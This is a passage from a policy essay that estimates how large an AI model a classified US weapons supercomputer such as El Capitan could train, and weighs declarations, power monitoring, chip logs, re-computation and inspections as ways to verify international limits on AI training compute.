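The clearest example is Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos that was running OpenAI's o3 model by August 2025 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists from all the weapons laboratories share the machine. Executive Gov lists the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among its research areas. Los Alamos still advertised Venado as the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer, but its rank would have been the same if it had still been used for open science.

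For El Capitan, the evidence is mostly plans. Besides the AI assistants and design tools it had announced, LLNL expected to use AI for manufacturing and for "digital twins", computer models that engineers keep matched to a real object. Kimberly Budil, the laboratory's director, suggested to Nextgov in January 2025 that AI might choose which experiment to do next. She also guaranteed that within two years her staff would be doing things nobody yet knew about. If she was right, even a complete list of El Capitan's workloads from that month would now be out of date.

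Lynx is a Livermore cluster of 952 nodes with Intel processors. Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* reports that it will do some classified work. Matt Leininger, a computing strategist at the laboratory, called simulation its "bread and butter" and said his colleagues were still working out how to use AI.

The next large machines will be built for both simulation and AI. NNSA plans two supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform (NNSA, 2026). *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as their dates and reports that the platform handles traditional simulation and AI agents on the same hardware. As laboratories buy more machines like these, it will be even harder to tell from the type of chip what a machine is used for.

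NNSA has also begun to use a commercial cloud provider for weapons work, setting up its first cloud environment authorised for Secret/Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* lists among its uses simulation and the first projects of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme for AI in science. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes NNSA administrator Brandon Williams as saying the government can no longer "set the pace" in AI and has to keep up with industry. If a register listed such hardware under the provider's name, readers might not even learn that a weapons agency was using it.

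Williams wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (War on the Rocks) that the Genesis Mission would connect the laboratories' supercomputers and use AI to improve warhead designs. His example was Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) credits AI, supercomputing and 3D printing with getting the vehicle from design to flight test faster and more cheaply.

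These accounts show that the laboratories run AI models and use them in design, but not that anyone has trained a large general-purpose model from scratch on a classified weapons computer. Adapting an existing model takes far less computation. For instance, training a model with 70 billion parameters on another 10 billion tokens of text takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, which El Capitan could do in less than five minutes.

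### What El Capitan could train

El Capitan's theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic is about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If the whole machine trained one model for 90 days and achieved 35 per cent of that speed, the total would be:

- 4.4 × 10¹⁹ × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- 90 days ≈ 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds
- Total ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. El Capitan could therefore match GPT-4's training computation in about 15 days and Grok 4's in slightly more than a year. These comparisons are rough because neither company has published its own figure.

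The 35 per cent is an assumption. Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge reached 32 to 38 per cent on Frontier, which also has AMD accelerators, but they used only a small part of the machine. When Singh, Bhatele and colleagues used 16,384 of Frontier's accelerators in 2024, they reached about 22 per cent. At that rate, El Capitan would do 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, still more than three times the estimate for GPT-4.

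The calculation also assumes that the machine rarely stops. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, and El Capitan has almost three times as many chips. Meta was still able to train more than 90 per cent of the time, so failures would probably delay a run on El Capitan but not prevent it.

The training data would not be much of an obstacle. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. That much text takes up roughly 80 terabytes. Someone could carry it into the building on a few hard disks, so an outsider monitoring the site's internet traffic would not detect it.

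None of this is evidence that Livermore has trained such a model or wants to. In 90 days, El Capitan could instead run 270,000 standard three-dimensional weapons problems, at the rate given in the laboratory's annual report. A small violation would be more tempting because it would displace less weapons work. El Capitan could reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 18 hours, in which it could otherwise run 2,250 standard problems.

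### Three kinds of rule

A declaration of capacity is most useful for a rule that limits capacity. If an agreement allows each state a certain number of H100-equivalents, the total across a state's declared clusters shows whether it is within its limit. Inspectors would still have to check that the figures were correct and that no cluster had been left out, but they could do so without learning what the chips computed.

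If training above a compute threshold is banned, declared capacity can rule out a violation only for clusters too small to exceed the threshold. An H100 running at its full theoretical 16-bit speed performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations in a year. Dividing the threshold by this number gives the fewest H100s that could reach it within a year.

| Threshold for a training run | Where it comes from | Cluster size needed to reach it in a year | El Capitan's time at 35% of maximum speed |
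|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Ban in the draft treaty | 32 H100-equivalents | 18 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | Extra duties for developers in the EU's AI Act | 320 H100-equivalents | 7.5 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | Reporting duty in the 2023 US order | 3,200 H100-equivalents | 75 days |

Declared capacity would show that many university and company clusters are too small to violate a limit set at the highest threshold, but at the lowest threshold it would rule out almost no cluster worth declaring. The sizes in the table would be about half as large if a developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, and a state could also combine several small clusters in one run. For any machine above the size listed for a threshold, the declaration shows only that a violation is possible.

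A reporting rule could cover clusters or large training runs. Declaring a cluster is enough to comply with the first kind of rule. Under the second, an owner that reports no large runs may have done none or may be hiding one, and officials cannot tell which from the size of its cluster. Officials can use the declaration to identify whom to ask, but the EU's AI Act would give them no right to ask about military systems, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

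### Ways to check what chips are doing

In their proposals for AI agreements, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, go beyond declaring hardware and discuss several ways to check how it is used. These methods suit commercial data centres better than weapons laboratories, where even the job schedule is secret.

Inspectors could look for signs of training in a site's power draw. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate for a moment and then wait to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls. Meta has described swings of tens of megawatts. These swings can disturb the electricity grid, and in 2025 engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published ways to smooth them out. An owner could use the same methods to hide a training run, and could truthfully justify them as protection for the grid.

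A detailed power record could also reveal too much. In 2020 Copos and Peisert showed that they could usually tell which scientific program a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was running from its power use. An inspector who learned to recognise a particular weapons code could track how often the laboratory ran it. An hourly average would be safer for the laboratory, but it would look much the same for any program that kept the chips busy.

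Traffic between the chips might be more informative. Chips that train a model must repeatedly combine results from across the cluster, whereas in many simulations each chip mostly exchanges data with the chips simulating neighbouring regions. Inspectors would have to attach equipment to the classified network to see the difference, and security officers would worry that the equipment could copy data as well as count it.

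Chips could log when they are used and how heavily. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets owners monitor their chips' power use, activity and location. An inspector would need logs that a dishonest owner cannot alter, which is much harder to achieve. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that the processor uses to prove it is running approved software, and showed that an attacker could also defeat the corresponding protection for Nvidia's AI chips. A state with a cluster on its own military base would have far more money and time than the researchers did.

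Accurate logs from a weapons laboratory would reveal the length and size of each job. The laboratory might agree to release only a total, such as the number of chip-hours spent on jobs above a certain size. For El Capitan, this total would show little about how the machine was used, because it would include large simulations as well as large AI jobs.

Sampled re-computation is a more direct test. The owner records the program, inputs and intermediate results of its work. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen parts of the calculation on a computer they trust and compare the answers. An owner that had secretly trained a model would have to invent a record of other work whose results matched when inspectors repeated it.

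The number of samples inspectors need depends on how long the violation lasts. A 90-day run takes up about a quarter of the year, so checking at eleven random moments would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. An 18-hour run takes up only a fifth of one per cent of the year, so they would need about 1,450 checks for the same chance.

Tests of this method have progressed, though mostly on models in use rather than in training. A computer can give slightly different answers to the same calculation because rounding depends on the order of the operations. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab put one question to a language model 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers fixed the order of the operations, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. Later that year Karvonen and colleagues could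 detect from a few hundred tokens that someone had replaced a model with a compressed version. In 2024 Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training runs exactly on different types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had about 120 million parameters.

At Livermore, checking a recorded calculation by running it again would require the weapons codes and warhead data, which are the laboratory's most sensitive secrets. The only acceptable way to do this would probably be on a sealed computer that both sides had examined and that output only "match" or "no match". A match would prove only that the machine had done the recorded calculation. Someone would still have to establish that the calculation was a simulation and not a training run labelled as one.

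Another proposal is to keep chips occupied with work that inspectors can check. Inspectors would fill the chips' memory with random data and require correct answers about it within a short time, which would leave no room for training and expose no secrets. HPL already does something similar by filling most of a machine's memory with random numbers and keeping the processors busy for hours. No one seems to have published a test designed to exclude AI training on a large cluster.

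This proposal suits chips that are supposed to be idle, but the laboratory needs El Capitan for its own work. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to keep the whole machine occupied for all but about 18 hours of the year. At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they could leave it free for 75 days a year, but the laboratory needs far more time than that to certify warheads.

Inspectors could also visit, interview the staff and look at the programs, but arms control's rules for protecting secrets would work badly here. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during an inspection. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but it would hide the evidence of a training run. The access procedure in the Iran nuclear deal, which could take up to 24 days, would also be too slow. In that time El Capitan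 could do about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the estimate for training GPT-4.

### Limits that ignore the mission

Supporters of declarations can reply that an agreement could limit each state's total computing capacity, regardless of what the chips are used for, and count weapons computers like any others. Inspectors would count chips, and the laboratories could keep their workloads secret. The New START treaty similarly limited how many missiles and bombers the United States and Russia could deploy, whatever their targets.

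This avoids the problem but limits how strict the agreement can be. To make a training run of 10²⁴ operations impossible within a year, a state would have to keep fewer than 32 H100-equivalents, and El Capitan has about 1,400 times as many. Any limit that leaves El Capitan in service also allows a training run several times as large as GPT-4's.

Such a limit could still prevent much larger training runs. A state limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents could keep El Capitan and have more than half its allowance left. If it used every chip to train one model for 90 days at 35 per cent of maximum speed, it would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly half the estimate for Grok 4. But as training becomes more efficient, negotiators would have to lower the limit to keep it equally restrictive, while the weapons laboratories are asking for larger machines.

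The laboratories would have a serious objection to a national limit on computing, because officials who wanted to resume explosive testing could cite it as a reason. Climate scientists and drug developers would also have to share the national allowance with the armed forces, even if they never trained a large model.

Weapons laboratories could instead build machines that, like LineShine, are poor at AI for their size. But if LineShine's processors are four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, the machine could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 35 per cent of its maximum 16-bit speed, slightly more than the estimate for training GPT-4. NNSA is moving towards machines that are better at AI, such as Mission and Vision.

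The easiest political compromise would be to exempt weapons computers from the limit. Each nuclear-armed state could then keep a machine of El Capitan's size outside the agreement, and other states would have to trust that it was used only to simulate warheads.
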